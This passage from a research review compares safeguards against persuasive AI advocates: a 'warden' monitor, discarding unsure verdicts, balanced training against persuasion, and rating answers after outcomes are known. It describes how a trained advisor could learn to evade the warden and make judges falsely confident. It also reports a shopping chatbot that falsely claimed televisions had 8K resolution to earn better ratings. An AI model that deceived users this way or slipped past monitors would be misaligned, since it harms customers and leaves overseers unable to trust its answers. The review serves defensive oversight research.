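A warden is also an AI system that persuades people. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5, and the false alarms show that it could talk them out of good decisions. Its notes are private, so the adviser can't answer a mistaken one, whereas the other side in a debate can reply to an independent critic's objections. UK AISI is looking for research on whether people ignore such assistants or follow them uncritically, and either would be a problem here.

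The warden had instructions to look for signs such as false urgency, guilt, fake authority and growing pressure. A calm, plausible falsehood shows none of these, and in one earlier experiment plain explanations misled model judges as much as deliberate persuasion did. The warden was most useful in the investment task, where the best choice could be calculated from the available odds and fees. A warden would probably catch more if it checked claims instead of only looking for suspicious behaviour.

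The adviser's messages also reach the warden, so a good enough persuader might win over both. Nobody trained the adviser in these experiments to get past the warden. A system in training would earn more reward whenever its wording didn't trigger a warning, so it might gradually learn what the warden overlooks.

Developers can check a warden by testing it on a mix of honest conversations and ones in which they have planted manipulation, then counting its misses and false alarms. This is more practical than adding a second warden to watch the first, because the second would need checking too. Since weak wardens did nearly as well as strong ones, developers could choose a small model and test it thoroughly. However, the tests would cover only the kinds of manipulation that developers have thought of.

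### Discarding verdicts the judge is unsure of

An overseer doesn't have to rule on everything. Carro and colleagues measured how accurate people's verdicts after a debate would be if developers kept only the confident ones. Accuracy was 61.3% across all verdicts, 74.0% among those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, and 75.0% among those with at least 85. The threshold of 85 kept only 27.6% of the verdicts.

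Of every 1,000 verdicts, the stricter filter keeps about 276, of which 207 are right and 69 wrong. It discards the other 724, about 406 of which are right. This may be acceptable in training, where a developer can collect more verdicts, but the remaining questions will mostly be ones people find easy. A reviewer deciding whether to release a system can't discard the case, so a reviewer who abstains has to delay the release or send the question to someone better equipped to answer it.

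The filter works because right verdicts came with more confidence than wrong ones. It keeps about 34% of the right verdicts and 18% of the wrong ones. If an advocate could raise the share of wrong verdicts that pass to 34%, accuracy would fall back to 61.3%, the same as with no filter, and the developer would have discarded about two-thirds of the data without improving accuracy. If half the wrong verdicts passed, accuracy would fall to 52%.

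A persuasive advocate might well make a judge much more confident but no more accurate, as happened in one project when people questioned a lone consultant. If only confident verdicts count towards the reward, training also favours arguments that make the judge feel certain. Weighting votes by confidence has the same weakness.

### Training a judge to resist and to accept

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that training a small Llama model only to resist persuasion also made it reject corrections. Their persuasion-balanced training teaches a model both to resist persuasion and to accept corrections. Two small models discuss a trivia question and write several alternative replies at each turn, so the conversation branches. A reply earns a point if its answer is right, and more points for each right answer later in its branch. The model being trained as a judge then learns to prefer the higher-scoring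 of two alternative replies, using a balanced mix of cases where it should keep its answer and cases where it should change it.

Training on dialogues between these small models also improved a much larger one, Llama-3.1-70B. It went from keeping 55% of its right answers to keeping 80%, and from accepting 62% of corrections to accepting 69%. Its accuracy on an even mix of the two cases rose from 58.0% to 74.6%. Before training, its accuracy on trivia questions dropped by 33 points when someone merely doubted its answer and asked if it was sure, but after training it didn't drop at all.

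The researchers then examined what determined when a smaller trained model switched answers. They could predict its choice 96% of the time, almost entirely from the probabilities it already assigned to its own answer and the alternative. The other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference, which is good protection against bluster. But the model will tend to accept falsehoods it already rates as plausible and reject surprising truths, and those are the cases where an overseer of a stronger system needs help.

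Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, found the same limit with a similar method. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions about safety and professional subjects such as law and health. A persuader sent three messages arguing for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, or for the right answer if it was wrong. The table gives the misleading and correction rates after the third message.

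| Protection | Misled, professional subjects | Corrected, professional subjects | Misled, safety | Corrected, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Instruction to be cautious | 95% | 99% | 81% | 87% |
| Training only to resist | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Training to resist and accept | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

Balanced training worked almost as well as it could have on safety questions. On professional subjects, the model still abandoned about three-quarters of its correct answers. It had initially answered only 37% of the professional questions correctly, compared with 72% of the safety questions, so it often had little basis for telling a correction from a lie.

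Across the seven small open models in the study, simply repeating a wrong answer changed 76% of correct verdicts, slightly more than giving evidence or logical arguments did. Repetition changed 32% of correct verdicts from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which generally knew more of the answers to begin with. Training can't supply knowledge that a judge lacks, though it can help the judge use what it already knows.

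### Asking for feedback after the consequences

A judge who can't predict whether advice is good may still recognise a bad result. In ordinary RLHF, people rate an answer straight away, so a system can get a high rating by making them too hopeful. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the evaluator rate the answer after seeing a simulation of what happens when the user acts on it.

Their main test used a shopping chatbot. A customer needs, say, a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see the features of the three models on sale. The researchers scored each outcome from the customer's point of view. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

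They trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement. A larger language model played the customer and supplied the ratings in both cases. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' actual results got worse. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The other chatbot told the customer that none of the televisions had it.

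The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why developers need the other three. People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a trial that ended with those ratings would have missed the difference. This was also a harder test than the others in some respects, because the chatbot trained against the protected feedback and so had ample opportunity to find a way around it.

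The method depends on keeping the simulated outcome independent of what the chatbot said. Here the simulator could look up whether the television had 8K resolution. If it had relied on the chatbot's description, the chatbot could have deceived the simulator as well as the customer. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator is safe if the chatbot can't influence it, because the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. But the chatbot might still learn to steer customers towards products that the simulator overrates.

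Hindsight also helps only when the outcome becomes visible. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing further, so they couldn't blame the chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase. A buyer notices a missing feature on a television at once, but a flaw in a research plan might take years to appear, and successful sabotage might never be noticed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

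### Comparing and combining the protections

| Protection | Main result | Cost | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 62.5% for panels of three people, against about 59% for individuals; almost no gain for small models | Several verdicts per question | Judges are usually right, and err on different questions |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 65.3% for the same panels | A confidence rating with each verdict | Judges are less sure when they are wrong |
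| Discussion | No clear gain for people; helped mixed panels of seven models; forced consensus did harm | More time, and less independent verdicts | Members know different things and don't simply conform |
| Warden | Manipulation of people fell from 65.4% to 30.4% | 8.6 points fewer good decisions with an honest adviser | The warden is trustworthy, and the advocate hasn't learned to evade it |
| Abstaining | Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0% | No verdict in 72.4% of cases | The advocate can't make wrong verdicts feel certain |
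| Balanced training | Misleading rate fell from 94% to 14% on safety questions, but only from 97% to 74% on professional subjects | Training on questions with known answers | The judge already finds the truth more plausible |
| Feedback in hindsight | Regret was 23%, against 64% with immediate ratings | Delay, or a simulator | The outcome is visible, and the advocate can't distort it |

The results come from different tasks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the protections. Feedback in hindsight has the most convincing evidence where outcomes are quick and clear, because the judge can see what happened instead of predicting it. Where outcomes are slow or unclear, a warden looks the most promising for human judges, though the evidence so far is one experiment with 120 people.

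Developers can combine these protections with one another, and with critics, word limits and checkable claims, but two protections that depend on the same thing can fail together. An advocate that makes judges overconfident weakens both abstaining and confidence-weighted voting. Sharing a warden can undo the benefit of a panel. Suppose three judges decide by majority vote and always follow their warden's advice, and a warden is wrong 10% of the time. If all three share one warden, the panel is also wrong 10% of the time. If each has a separate warden and the wardens err independently, the panel is wrong 2.8% of the time.
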